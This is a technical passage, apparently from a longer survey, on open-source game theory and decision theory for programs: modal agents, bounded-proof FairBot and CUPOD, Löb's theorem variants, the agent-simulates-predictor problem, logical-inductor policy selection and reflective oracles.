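No modal agent, however, can both defect against DefectBot and cooperate with every member of WaitFairBot, a family of slow cooperators described by Barasz and colleagues. Each WaitFairBot defects at every level up to some number K. Above K, it cooperates only if its opponent cooperated at every level from K to the one just below the current level. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot settles on defection by some level, and K can be set above that level. WaitFairBot acts exactly like DefectBot up to level K, so the agent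 is already defecting at level K, and both players defect from then on. A FairBot that uses PA+(K+1) instead of PA cooperates with WaitFairBot despite the delay, but it fails to cooperate with a member of the family that has a larger K.

### Modal UDT

The same method applies to modal UDT, a version of UDT. The world must also be a modal formula that gives the outcome in terms of the agent's action and what is provable about it. Like the 2015 algorithm of Soares and Fallenstein, modal UDT looks for proofs about the best outcomes first and acts on the first proof it finds. The designer may replace PA with PA+n for a chosen n.

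Suppose the agent in the five-and-ten problem checks action 5 before action 10. It first looks for a proof that if it returns 5, its utility is 10. In this world, that conditional is true only if the agent does not return 5, so it is equivalent to "the agent returns 10".

| Level | "Returning 5 leads to 10" counts as provable | "Returning 10 leads to 10" counts as provable | Agent returns |
|---|---|---|---|
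| 0 | yes | yes | 5 |
| 1 | no | yes | 10 |
| 2 | no | yes | 10 |

The agent returns 10, although PA cannot prove it. If PA could prove it, the agent would return 5.

The calculation also reproduces the failures of other search orders. Suppose an agent first asks whether returning 5 leads to 5 and whether returning 10 leads to 0, keeps the first utility it can prove for each action, and takes the action with the higher utility. At level 0 both conditionals count as provable, so the agent returns 5. This makes both conditionals true at level 0, so they count as provable at level 1 and the agent returns 5 again, as it does at every later level. The first two rows therefore contain the spurious proof that took nine lines to derive using Löb's theorem.

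In the forum question *algorithmic formalization of fdt*, a reader asked for an "FDTbot" that would take a decision problem and return FDT's recommendation, as a chess program returns a move. One person replied with a link to a Haskell implementation of modal UDT, noting that FDT is a family of theories while modal UDT is one specific algorithm, and that the algorithm as stated requires a hypercomputer (an imagined machine that can compute what no ordinary program can). The Haskell program is possible because it calculates the agent's answer from the two formulas instead of searching for a proof.

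The method does not cover arbitrary source code, so anyone who wants to use it must first translate the problem into a modal formula. If a program cooperates exactly when the search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture halts, we cannot work out what it does from a table of levels. The method also doesn't cover a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, because a modal agent treats two opponents alike if PA proves that they behave alike.

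Results about modal agents can also fail for other programs. JustBot cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. Its source code differs from FairBot's, but no modal agent treats the two differently, so none can exploit JustBot. An ordinary program can exploit it by comparing its opponent's source code with FairBot's, cooperating if they match and defecting otherwise.

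### FairBot with a limited proof search

A real program can't search for proofs forever, so FairBot(k) checks only proofs of at most k symbols. It cooperates if one of them shows that its opponent cooperates and defects otherwise, so it always halts. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) considers FairBot(k) playing against itself. When k is large enough, both copies cooperate. This is surprising because each copy needs a proof that the other cooperates, and neither is instructed to go first, so it seems that both searches will reach their limit and both programs will defect. Critch reports that he put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and that all of them either got it wrong or gave an invalid argument.

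The proof needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which Critch published in a journal in 2019. It has conditions on the proof system, on the cost of checking proofs, and on the length limit:

- The proof system can express every computable function, can write a number k in about log k symbols, and allows abbreviations.
- There is a computable function E such that, if a sentence has a proof of n symbols, then a proof of at most E(n) symbols shows that it has one. The system itself can also prove that this holds.
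- The length limit f(k) is computable and grows faster than E(c · log k) for every constant c.

Write □ₙP for "P has a proof of at most n symbols", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. The theorem says that if the system proves

for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

then there is some number K such that the system proves p(k) for all k above K.

For the two copies of FairBot(k), p(k) is "FairBot(k) cooperates with FairBot(k)", and f(k) is k. The hypothesis follows from the program's text, since FairBot(k) cooperates exactly when it finds a proof of p(k) within the limit. The condition on f is easy to satisfy if E(n) grows in proportion to n, which Critch thinks is reasonable to expect of practical proof checkers.

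The argument for mutual defection assumes that a proof about the other program has to follow that program's search, which contains a search of its own, and so on. Critch's proof avoids this with a self-referential sentence. Choose a limit g(k) that is much smaller than k but grows faster than log k. Let ψ(k) be a sentence equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". The proof then goes as follows:

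1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. Then there is also a fairly short proof that it has one.
2. Putting these two proofs together gives a proof of p(k). For large k, it has at most k symbols.
3. By the text of FairBot(k), p(k) is then true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k). This is what ψ(k) states, so the system has proved ψ(k) for all large k.
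5. That general proof has some fixed length. Applying it to a particular k adds only about log k symbols, so for large k the result is a proof of ψ(k) with at most g(k) symbols.
6. The supposition in step 1 is therefore true, and so is p(k).

The proof that each copy finds consists of one general argument and the digits of k. It does not need a record of either search, which would be far longer than k.

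Critch extended the result to pairs of different programs. A program with limit k is fair if the system proves that the program cooperates whenever there is a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) symbols that its opponent cooperates, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's text. For a suitable function G, any two fair programs cooperate once both of their limits are large enough, even if the limits differ. If E grows in proportion to n, then G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² is enough.

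He also uses the result to argue against causal decision theory, which would advise one of two FairBots to switch to D and get 3 instead of 2. No program can get 3 against FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent cooperates.

### DUPOC against CUPOD

How far the results about modal agents carry over to programs with a length limit is disputed. Barasz and colleagues wrote that, with the right parameters, all their theorems hold for programs that halt. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, thought it unclear whether existing results in logic are enough to give a bounded version of every modal agent.

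FairBot(k) is also known as DUPOC(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its mirror image, CUPOD(k), cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. The limit k on proof length matters even in the easiest cases. CUPOD(10) cooperates with DefectBot because no proof that DefectBot defects fits into ten symbols. CUPOD(10⁹) defects, since a billion symbols, or about 200,000 pages, are more than enough for such a proof. If k is large, two copies of CUPOD(k) both defect, for the same reason that two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate.

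What happens when DUPOC(k) plays CUPOD(k)? Critch and colleagues listed this as an open problem. With no limit on proof length, both programs are modal agents and the table takes three lines:

| Level | DUPOC cooperates | CUPOD cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | no |
| 1 | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes |

DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, since CUPOD cooperates only because its proof search fails, and PA cannot prove that any proof search fails. This reason no longer applies when proofs are limited to k symbols, because the system can prove that a particular finite search fails. The question is then whether such a proof fits within k symbols.

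In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) answer the question for one proof system without estimating proof lengths. They consider only mutually halting sets of programs, in which every program halts and returns an action when given any program in the set as its opponent. Otherwise, some pairs would have no outcome. A program that only runs a limited proof search always halts, but programs that run one another may not.

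Their proof system, S, is PA with two extra symbols for the actions C and D. One new axiom makes one symbol stand for 0 and the other for 1, without fixing which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols it contains. Exchanging the symbols for C and D throughout a proof in S gives another valid proof of the same length. A sentence therefore has a proof of at most k symbols if and only if the sentence with C and D exchanged does.

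Exchanging C and D in the text of DUPOC(k) gives CUPOD(k). Suppose DUPOC(k) returns x and CUPOD(k) returns y when they play each other. If we exchange the actions in both programs, every search succeeds or fails as before, so each program returns the opposite action. But the exchange also turns each program into the other, so the same two programs are still playing each other. So y is the opposite of x, which means one program cooperates and the other defects. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC(k) defects and CUPOD(k) cooperates. This holds for every k, including limits too small for any proof.

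Sentences in S refer to programs by number, but exchanging the two action symbols would leave an ordinary number unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues therefore refer to each program by an expression containing both symbols, so that the exchange turns the name of DUPOC(k) into the name of CUPOD(k). They claim the result only for S. In a system where C is 0 and D is 1, a proof that a program returns 0 might be shorter than the corresponding proof that its mirror image returns 1, and the argument would not apply.

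### Errors and open cases

Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in the earlier paper's treatment of DIMCID(k), a program that defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Once k is large enough, DIMCID(k) defects against every program, even CooperateBot, which never defects. Critch and colleagues had stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot. If the system proves that DIMCID(k) defects, then "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" follows, because its "if" clause is false. DIMCID(k) then finds a proof of that conditional and defects. Since a proof that it defects would lead it to defect, the bounded version of Löb's theorem implies that it does. The conditional is spurious in the same way as "returning 10 leads to 0" in the five-and-ten problem. It also follows that DUPOC(k) and DIMCID(k) both defect when they meet, which settles another of the open problems.

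Other pairs remain undecided because one program's choice depends on proving that another program's search fails, and such a proof does not always fit within the search limit. Consider a program that searches proofs of up to k symbols for a proof that it defects against itself, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, making the proof wrong, so the search fails and the program defects. No proof of at most k symbols can show that the search fails and the program therefore defects, because the search would have found that proof.

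In general, the length of these proofs depends on the length of S's shortest proof that it has no contradiction of up to n symbols. Pudlak's bounds put that length between two fixed powers of n. It is unknown whether about n symbols are enough, and Duclaux and colleagues show that the outcomes of several games depend on this. In one, a program searches for a proof that its opponent's text is identical to CUPOD(k), defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. It cooperates with DUPOC(k), which cooperates in return only if it can prove, within k symbols, that the program's search fails. For large k, finding that proof would mean that S can prove in about k symbols that it has no contradiction of up to about k symbols. This difficulty would not arise if the program compared its opponent's text with CUPOD(k) directly.

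Critch and colleagues' doubt was therefore justified in at least one important case. A PrudentBot that uses the limit k for both its tests exists and halts, but whether two copies of it cooperate for large k depends on the same unsolved problem, as does the outcome of its game with DUPOC(k). The original PrudentBot could use PA+1 to prove that a search in PA fails, whereas a program with a length limit can only be given a larger limit. By Pudlak's upper bound, some power of k would be enough for the second test, but each copy would also have to prove within its first limit that the other's second test succeeds.

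Duclaux and colleagues wrote their results in Lean 4, a programming language whose core program, the kernel, checks mathematical proofs step by step. Language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines under the authors' direction, but who wrote a proof does not matter once the kernel has accepted it. Twelve of the programs form 78 pairs, counting each program paired with itself, and Lean confirms a definite outcome for 69 of them. For the other nine, it confirms only what the outcome would be under each answer to an open question about proof length.

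The kernel checks that the theorems follow from the definitions, but only readers can judge whether the definitions express what was intended. Ten definitions need this judgement, including those of a program, of the length of a proof and of what it means for a program to return an action. Readers also have to trust the library of mathematical logic that the work builds on.

Lean did not run the programs either. The searches are finite but far too long, so Duclaux and colleagues proved what each program returns. Many of the outcomes hold only for "sufficiently large" k, with no figure given. More than half of the code, about 96,000 lines, replaces Critch and colleagues' assumption that the function E(n) grows in proportion to n. For S, Duclaux and colleagues prove only that E grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16, which is still enough to show that two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate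 once k is large enough. But (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays above k until k reaches about 3 × 10³², so even ignoring constants, this proof does not guarantee cooperation for smaller k, though it may begin at much lower values.

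## Can a program do worse because it can compute more?

Two copies of FairBot(k) cooperate once their limit on proof length is large enough, so more computing power helps them. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, more computing power hurts the agent. The AI researcher Gary Drescher proposed the variant in April 2010, based on Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios that Wei Dai and others had discussed. Slepnev posted it in 2011, with a formal version, as "Agent simulates predictor". The predictor has little computing power and relies on general reasoning about the agent. The agent has enough computing power to work out, before it chooses, exactly what the predictor did.

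In the formal version both programs search for proofs. The agent is a proof-searching agent like Slepnev's from 2010. It checks all PA proofs of at most M symbols and takes the action with the highest proven utility. The predictor checks only proofs of at most N symbols, with N much smaller than M, but it uses PA+1, which has the extra axiom that PA is consistent. As code:

```
def world():
    if PA+1 proves "agent() == 1" in at most N symbols:
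        opaque = 1000000
    elif PA+1 proves "agent() == 2" in at most N symbols:
        opaque = 0
    else:
        opaque = fallback
    if agent() == 1:
        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

A reader pointed out that Slepnev had not specified what the predictor does if it finds no proof, so "fallback" here can be either amount. M has to be large enough for a proof that records the predictor's whole search. With an alphabet of 20 symbols and N at 1,000, that record is more than 10^1301 symbols long.

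### Why the agent takes both boxes

Let X be the amount in the opaque box.

1. The agent can trace the predictor's search, so it finds proofs of "if agent() returns 1, then world() returns X" and "if agent() returns 2, then world() returns X + 1,000".
2. Suppose the agent nevertheless returns 1. Then it must have found another theorem, that returning 1 leads to some Y of at least X + 1,000.
3. The record of the agent's run is a PA proof that it returns 1. Together with the two theorems about that action, this means that PA proves world() returns both X and Y, which is a contradiction.
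4. PA is consistent, so the agent returns 2.

This argument never uses the value of X, so the predictor can follow it without first determining what it will put in the box. The proof needs only the definitions of the programs and the two limits, so it fits into N symbols if N is reasonably large and M has a short definition. The predictor needs its extra axiom for step 4. It finds the proof and leaves the box empty, and the agent gets 1,000.

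A program whose only instruction is to return 1 gets 1,000,000, because the predictor can easily prove what it does. A comment on *Predictable Exploration* explains why the proof-searching agent also gets 1,000,000 if its limit is low enough. When the record of the agent's whole run fits into N symbols, the agent can prove that if it returns 1, the predictor will find a proof of this and fill the box. This requires showing only that the predictor will find the proof, not that PA+1 is sound. No theorem with a higher utility can lead the agent to choose differently, because it would then have to receive that utility, which is possible only if the predictor had proved a falsehood.

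So the same design gets 1,000,000 with a small budget and 1,000 with a large one. The larger budget does harm because the agent uses all of it before choosing. A program with limit M could stop early and return 1, and Nesov suggested that the agent might decide quickly so that the predictor has a chance to reason about it. But the agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* has no rule for stopping early.

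### Stronger axioms and longer searches

Without its extra axiom, the predictor could not predict this agent. As in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, any PA proof of what the agent returns must be nearly as long as the agent's own limit, or longer, so none fits into N symbols.

The predictor would therefore use its fallback, and the agent would trace this and take both boxes. The agent would get 1,000 if the fallback is an empty box and 1,001,000 if it is a full one. With PA+1, the agent gets 1,000 in either case. One reader thought the predictor's advantage was unfair to the agent. The designer can't remove this advantage by giving the agent a matching axiom about the predictor's system, because two systems that each prove the other consistent are both inconsistent.

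*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) separates the two kinds of advantage more clearly. One program can search all proofs in PA, which requires a halting oracle. The other can search only proofs of at most N symbols, but it searches in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which prove that PA is sound. The results rest on a lemma. If a program A returns 1 or 2, and ZFC has a short proof that A finishes within N steps, then ZFC also has a short proof, of about log N symbols, that A returns 1 if and only if PA proves that it does. If PA proves that A returns 1, then A does return 1, because PA is sound. Conversely, if A returns 1, PA can prove it by tracing the run.

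Suppose first that the agent uses ZFC and the short search, while the predictor uses PA and the unlimited search. The agent looks for proofs of the best outcomes first, as in the 2015 algorithm of Soares and Fallenstein. By the lemma, it can prove that the predictor will predict its action correctly. It finds no proof that either action leads to 1,001,000, but it finds a proof that returning 1 leads to 1,000,000, so it returns 1.

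With the theories swapped, the agent searches for proofs in PA and the predictor searches in ZFC. If the box is full, the agent can trace the predictor's search and prove that returning 2 leads to 1,001,000, so it returns 2. If the box is empty, the highest payoff it can prove is 1,000, from returning 2, so it again returns 2. The predictor quickly proves all this in ZFC and leaves the box empty.

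A commenter on the post notes that in the second case the agent's system can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent, so one could argue that taking both boxes is right. The commenter still worries that PA proves that returning 1 leads to 0 but not that it leads to 1,000,000. PA proves the first conditional by computing that the box is empty. The agent then treats the box's contents as fixed, as a causal reasoner would, although the predictor based them on reasoning about the agent.

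Giving both sides halting oracles does not remove the problem. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* (2015), which credits Jessica Taylor with the idea, describes a version without length limits. The predictor uses a halting oracle to find out what ZFC proves. The agent has a second-level oracle, which answers halting questions about programs that can themselves call a halting oracle. It uses this to find out what follows from PA plus every true statement of the form "all numbers pass this test" (such as "program p never halts"), where a program can run the test on any number.

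The agent's system can settle whether ZFC proves that the agent returns 1, because this is an ordinary halting question, so it can work out what is in the box. ZFC proves that the agent's system is sound, and can therefore show that the agent will return 2 whatever the box contains. The agent gets 1,000 again. If the agent and the predictor swap systems and oracles, the agent gets 1,000,000. In both 2015 versions, the agent one-boxes when it can't compute the prediction and its axioms show that the predictor is reliable. The oracles make the problem easier to state exactly, but they don't help an agent that can compute the prediction.

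### A predictor with a time limit

In 2012 Slepnev published an attempted solution to a related case, the limited predictor problem, and gave Wei Dai much of the credit. In this problem, the predictor runs the agent for N steps. If the agent hasn't finished by then, the predictor assumes it will take both boxes.

The agent from *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* solves this problem if N is large enough and the predictor can carry out the agent's oracle calls. The oracle answers instantly, so the agent takes few steps. If PA can prove that the agent takes fewer than N steps, it can also prove that the prediction will be correct, and the agent returns 1.

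Without an oracle, an exhaustive proof search usually fails. Suppose N is a random number with 100 binary digits, so it has no description much shorter than its digits. Any proof about world() has to include the program's text, which contains N, so the proof is more than 100 bits long. There are 2^100 strings of 100 bits, which is more than N, so the agent can't reach the proof before the predictor stops watching. Making N larger doesn't help, because a larger random number takes more digits to write. A program that returns 1 immediately, without analysing the problem, would still get 1,000,000.

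An agent can succeed if N is large but has a short definition. Slepnev's algorithm for this case resembles his agent from the same year that used the chicken rule without an oracle, but it also tracks its own running time. Let L be the length of the correct proof, and g(L) an upper bound on the time the agent takes if it stops at that length. The agent succeeds whenever N is larger than g(L). To apply the chicken rule, it must search proofs of up to 10^L symbols, so for L = 1,000 it has to check about 20^(10^1000) strings. An N of 10^(10^(10^4)) is large enough and takes only a few symbols to write, but the agent fails for any N that a real computer could count to.

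This method requires the agent to have the definition of N and a provable bound on its own running time. Slepnev's broader point was that a program can choose how long it runs as well as what it returns. He expected the algorithm to handle problems where the utility depends only on the running time and the answer, and where returning the same answer sooner never lowers the utility.

The same idea is harder to apply to a predictor that reasons with stronger axioms. According to the comment on *Predictable Exploration*, the agent would need to stop early enough to prove that the predictor could still work out its action, but late enough to have checked that the predictor's limited search reaches no false results. Otherwise the agent can't rule out that waiting would get it the money in both boxes. The commenter thinks such a stopping point is very unlikely to exist, because of the version of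 Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

### Choosing a policy early

Abram Demski expected better results from an agent that uses probabilities. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) describes an agent that uses a logical inductor, a computable process that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about itself, and improves them as it runs. The agent can run the inductor up to stage n, but it first stops at a much earlier stage, f(n), to estimate the expected utility of various policies and pick the one with the highest estimate. A policy is a program that takes the inductor's later probabilities as input and returns an action. The agent then runs the inductor to stage n and takes the action the policy returns.

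The predictor runs its own inductor to a stage between f(n) and n, so it can reproduce the choice of policy but not all of the agent's later reasoning. When the agent chooses its policy, it doesn't yet know what the predictor will do, so it can expect a policy of one-boxing to lead to a full box. A logical inductor can learn to trust a stronger proof system because that system has been right before, whereas the agent that reasons in PA would have needed a proof.

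Suppose the predictor fills the box if it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%. The best policy is to one-box with a probability just above 95%, which yields about 1,000,050 on average. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to the probability, lowering that probability by one percentage point costs the agent 10,000 and gains it 10, so the best policy is to always one-box.

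The agent also occasionally tries out policies to learn what they lead to. With ordinary exploration, an agent learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably, which is of little use when the outcome depends on a prediction. This agent picks its experiments at the early stage, so other agents that run for longer can predict them. It therefore learns what happens when it predictably one-boxes.

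The designer has to choose f in advance, and Demski offers no principle for doing so. He calls the method "just a dirty trick". The agent must choose its policy late enough to have good beliefs but before it knows the prediction. The right moment also depends on the problem. In one of Demski's examples, a creator runs an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers, which leaves the agent worse off but is better than never existing. If the agent can infer that it exists before it chooses its policy, it no longer has a reason to plant them.

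Richard Ngo suggested using an even earlier stage to decide how the early stage should choose. Martín Soto replied that each extra level protects the agent against learning too much too soon, but gives more control to a stage that knows very little. He thinks the problem has no general solution, and designers can only look for a function f that works well in the situations they expect. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for such problems at the beginning and decide as soon as it finds one. Demski answered that the inductor's first beliefs are not good enough for the agent to recognise them.

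Demski also believes that his method fails on a problem called Troll Bridge, no matter how slowly f grows. A troll blows up a bridge exactly when the agent crosses it as an experiment. If the agent could prove that crossing is bad, it would cross only as an experiment, and crossing would then be bad. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that crossing is bad, so it stays off the bridge except when experimenting. Demski only sketches the proof and had not checked it in detail, and Paul Christiano was not convinced by it.

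### Is the problem fair?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory can do well on every problem, since somebody can always write a problem that punishes a given theory. They defend Newcomb's problem as fair because the prediction depends on what the agent decides, not on how it decides. Chris Leong, in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* (2019), doubts that this defence applies when the predictor can only follow sufficiently simple algorithms.

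In the limited predictor problem, a program that returns 1 immediately gets 1,000,000, while one that returns 1 after N + 1 steps gets 0, because the predictor has already stopped and left the box empty. The payoff therefore depends on how long the program takes as well as what it returns. But the predictor treats all programs that return 1 within N steps alike, whatever decision theory they use.

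One participant in the discussion had defined three classes of fair problems for UDT: one-player games written as decision trees, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas in provability logic. "Agent simulates predictor" fits none of them, and the participant agreed with Leong that it doesn't seem fair in spirit. But the participant had not been able to define such a class for programs without oracles, so not fitting the existing three is weak evidence that the problem is unfair.

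Another reply defended the problem by repeating it over many rounds, with a logical inductor as the predictor that has the results of all earlier rounds. If the agent follows a consistent policy, the predictor eventually learns it, whatever the agent's source code. The box would then be full for a slow program that always returns 1, as it is for a fast one. This makes the repeated problem fair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, but it does so by giving the predictor evidence that it lacks in a single round.

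Others questioned why fairness should matter. One participant argued that there is no point in defining a class of problems that excludes this one if some theory can solve it without doing worse elsewhere, and that the problem captures something about real bargaining. In a game these researchers have called the "stupid winner paradox", two players each write down a sum and receive that sum unless the total exceeds $10, in which case both get nothing. If one player is a simple program that always demands $9, an opponent who can predict this can do no better than ask for $1.

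Leong suspected that a theory that did well on such problems would do badly on others. The other participant replied that a program could first identify the kind of problem it faces and then apply whichever theory suits that problem. In "Agent simulates predictor", though, the program would have to finish identifying the problem while the predictor could still follow its reasoning. Demski's choice of f is subject to the same constraint.

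## Can a program have a correct probability for its own output?

The contrarian program defeats any predictor it can call, as long as the predictor makes one definite forecast. A probability commits the predictor to less. Suppose that programs can call a device, oracle(M, p), that answers the question "is the probability that program M returns 1 greater than p?" with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The following program asks about itself and does the opposite:

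```
def liar():
    if oracle(liar, 1/2) == 1:
        return 0
    return 1
```

Either definite answer is wrong, for the same reason as with the contrarian program.

Now let the device answer 1 with probability x, so that liar() returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If x is one half, so is this probability, and the right answer is strictly no, because one half is not greater than one half. But if we accept either answer in a borderline case, a device that tosses a fair coin makes no mistake. No other x works. If x were 0.4, liar() would return 1 with probability 0.6, and the device should have answered 1 every time.

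### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, turned this idea into a definition. They consider programs that may toss coins and call the oracle. An oracle is reflective if it meets these conditions for every such program M that halts with probability 1 and returns 0 or 1, and for every fraction p between 0 and 1:

- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, oracle(M, p) returns 1.
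- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, oracle(M, p) returns 0.
- If M returns 1 with probability exactly p, oracle(M, p) may return 1 with any fixed probability.

Separate calls to the oracle are independent, even with the same query, so two runs of liar() return different values half the time. The world programs for Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma relied on every call to agent() returning the same value, but the values can differ when agent() queries the oracle in a borderline case.

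A program can find a probability to any precision by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Suppose M returns 1 with probability 0.3. The oracle answers 0 for p = 1/2, 1 for p = 1/4, 0 for p = 3/8 and 0 for p = 5/16, so the probability lies between 0.25 and 0.3125. Each call halves the interval, so after ten calls its width is 1/1,024. The method never runs M, so a program can apply it to itself without starting an endless recursion.

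When a program applies the method to liar(), the oracle answers the first question randomly. If the answer is 1, the next questions are about 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on. The oracle answers 0 to all of them, and the interval shrinks toward 1/2 from above. If the first answer is 0, the interval shrinks toward 1/2 from below.

No finite number of calls to the oracle can show that the probability is exactly one half. If a program could establish this about its own output, it could return 1 in that case and otherwise return the output to which the oracle assigned the lower probability, so no oracle could give the correct probability for it.

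### Why such an oracle exists

It is not obvious that one oracle can meet all these conditions together, because changing its answer about one program can change what many others do. The simplest cases involve a single query. Compare liar() with a program that returns whatever the oracle answers about it:

```
def copier():
    return oracle(copier, 1/2)
```

If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the definition requires the following:

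| x | Required answer about liar() | Required answer about copier() |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/2 | always 1 | always 0 |
| exactly 1/2 | either, with any probability | either, with any probability |
| above 1/2 | always 0 | always 1 |

The oracle is consistent if the table allows its actual behaviour. For liar(), the required probability of answering 1 is 1 when x is below one half and 0 when x is above it. At one half, every probability is allowed, including x, so the oracle can be consistent there. If the definition had fixed the answer in borderline cases, the required probability would never have equalled x.

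Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends this reasoning to many queries at once. It concerns rules that assign a set of points to each point in a closed, bounded region without holes or dents. Each set must be non-empty and must contain every point between any two of its members. If a sequence of points and a sequence of points from their assigned sets both converge, the second limit must belong to the set assigned to the first. Under these conditions, some point belongs to its own set. There are infinitely many queries, so Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano use a version that Ky Fan proved in 1952 for infinitely many dimensions.

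In their proof, a point consists of two lists, one giving the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query and the other giving the probability that each program returns 1. The rule revises the first list as in the table. It revises the second by running every program for one step. If the step is a coin toss, the program's new probability is the average of the probabilities of returning 1 from the two states it could reach. If the step is an oracle call, the average is weighted by the probabilities in the first list. A pair of lists that this revision can leave unchanged describes a reflective oracle.

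The theorem guarantees that such a pair exists but gives no way to find it. The proof also shows that one can fix the oracle's answers to some queries in advance and still satisfy the conditions on all the others.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

The table allows three values of x for copier(). If the oracle always gives the same answer, whether 0 or 1, copier() always returns that answer. If the oracle tosses a fair coin, copier() returns 1 half the time, which the borderline condition permits. Since one can fix in advance how the oracle answers this query, a reflective oracle exists for each of the three values.

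The source code of copier() therefore doesn't determine what it returns, or even how likely each output is. One oracle assigns probability 1 to the program returning 1, another assigns probability 0, and both are correct because the program's output follows the oracle's forecast. Checking the forecast against the program's behaviour can't reveal a mistake either, since the two always agree.

This matters when the outputs have different payoffs. Suppose world() returns 10 if copier() returns 1, and 0 otherwise. If the oracle always answers 0, copier() returns 0 and so does world(), even though copier() had a correct probability for its own output. The obvious remedy is for the program to use the oracle's forecasts to compare actions instead of copying the forecasts.

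### An agent that consults the oracle

Fallenstein and Taylor's joint work with Christiano includes such an agent. It has a version of the world program, world(a), that takes the agent's action as an input, and its utilities lie between 0 and 1. Let u(a) be the utility of world(a). The agent uses a helper program E that returns 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2,

and it returns the oracle's answer to the question whether this probability is above one half. If action 1 has the higher expected utility, the probability is above one half and the agent returns 1. If action 0 has the higher expected utility, the agent returns 0. In a tie it may return either.

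In one of Fallenstein and colleagues' examples, action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15. These payoffs have utilities of 1 and 0.75, so E returns 1 with probability 0.375. The oracle therefore answers 0, and the agent takes the $20.

The agent makes a single oracle call and never runs the world program, so it always halts, even if the world contains other agents that reason about it in the same way. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that several such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing only their own strategy. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. If either player favoured one side, the other could exploit it, so each must play heads with probability one half, which the oracle's random answers make possible.

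Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. Suppose two agents get 10 each if both return 1, 5 each if both return 0, and nothing if they differ. With one oracle, both return 1. With another, both return 0, and each is right to do so given its correct forecast of the other. With a third, each returns 1 with probability 1/3, which makes the two actions equally good and gives each agent about 3.33 on average. Forecasts can still be self-fulfilling when agents compare actions, because each agent's forecast of the other depends on the oracle's answers about both.

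The agent also takes world(a) as given. Someone has to write it and decide where the action enters the world, which is the hardest part of the problem for UDT and FDT. Fallenstein and colleagues follow causal decision theory and change only the agent's own action. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies, with the payoffs divided by 3 to lie between 0 and 1 and with 1 standing for cooperation, E returns 1 with probability 1/3, so both copies defect. Each copy has a correct probability for the other's move but does not treat that move as depending on its own.

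### What an ordinary program can compute

An ordinary program can compute suitable answers for some finite lists of queries, provided that every program on the list halts whatever answers it receives, makes only queries on the list, and makes at most B oracle calls. One can then write each program's probability of returning 1 as a formula in the oracle's answer probabilities. If x is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to a query about the program, the formula is 1 − x for liar() and 1 − x² for a program that queries the oracle about itself twice and returns 0 only if both answers are 1. If the second program's query is again whether its probability of returning 1 exceeds one half, the oracle has to answer 1 with probability √(1/2), or about 0.707.

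Fallenstein and colleagues turn a list of n queries into a game with n(2B + 1) players, or three players for liar(). A main player represents the oracle's answer. Its payoff is the probability that the program returns 1 if it chooses 1, and p if it chooses 0. The payoff for choosing 1 must depend on how often the oracle answers 1, but the main player must not be able to change that frequency while responding to it. The game therefore includes a copy player, whose choices are used to calculate this payoff, and an auxiliary player, whose contest with the copy player forces it to randomise exactly as the main player does. In any Nash equilibrium, the main players' probabilities are correct oracle answers, so any method for finding equilibria will find them.

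The calculation has to follow each program to the end for every combination of answers. A program that tried to do this for a list containing itself would never halt, so the list would not qualify.

No ordinary program can do the same for all queries. Suppose one could compute the oracle's probability of answering 1 to any query, to within one third. A new program could then compute this probability for the query about itself with p = 1/2, and return 0 if the result was above one half and 1 otherwise. This program tosses no coins and always halts, so it returns 1 with probability 0 or 1, and the oracle must give the correct answer about it with certainty. An error of less than one third leaves the computed probability on the correct side of one half, so the program would return the opposite of the oracle's correct answer, which is a contradiction. liar() avoids this contradiction because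 it receives only a random answer from the oracle, whereas the new program would compute the probability of that answer.

### Approaching an oracle by trial and error

A reflective oracle can still be limit computable, meaning that a program's guesses about it eventually settle on the right answers, though the program gives no signal when they have. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs one using a search that sometimes has to backtrack.

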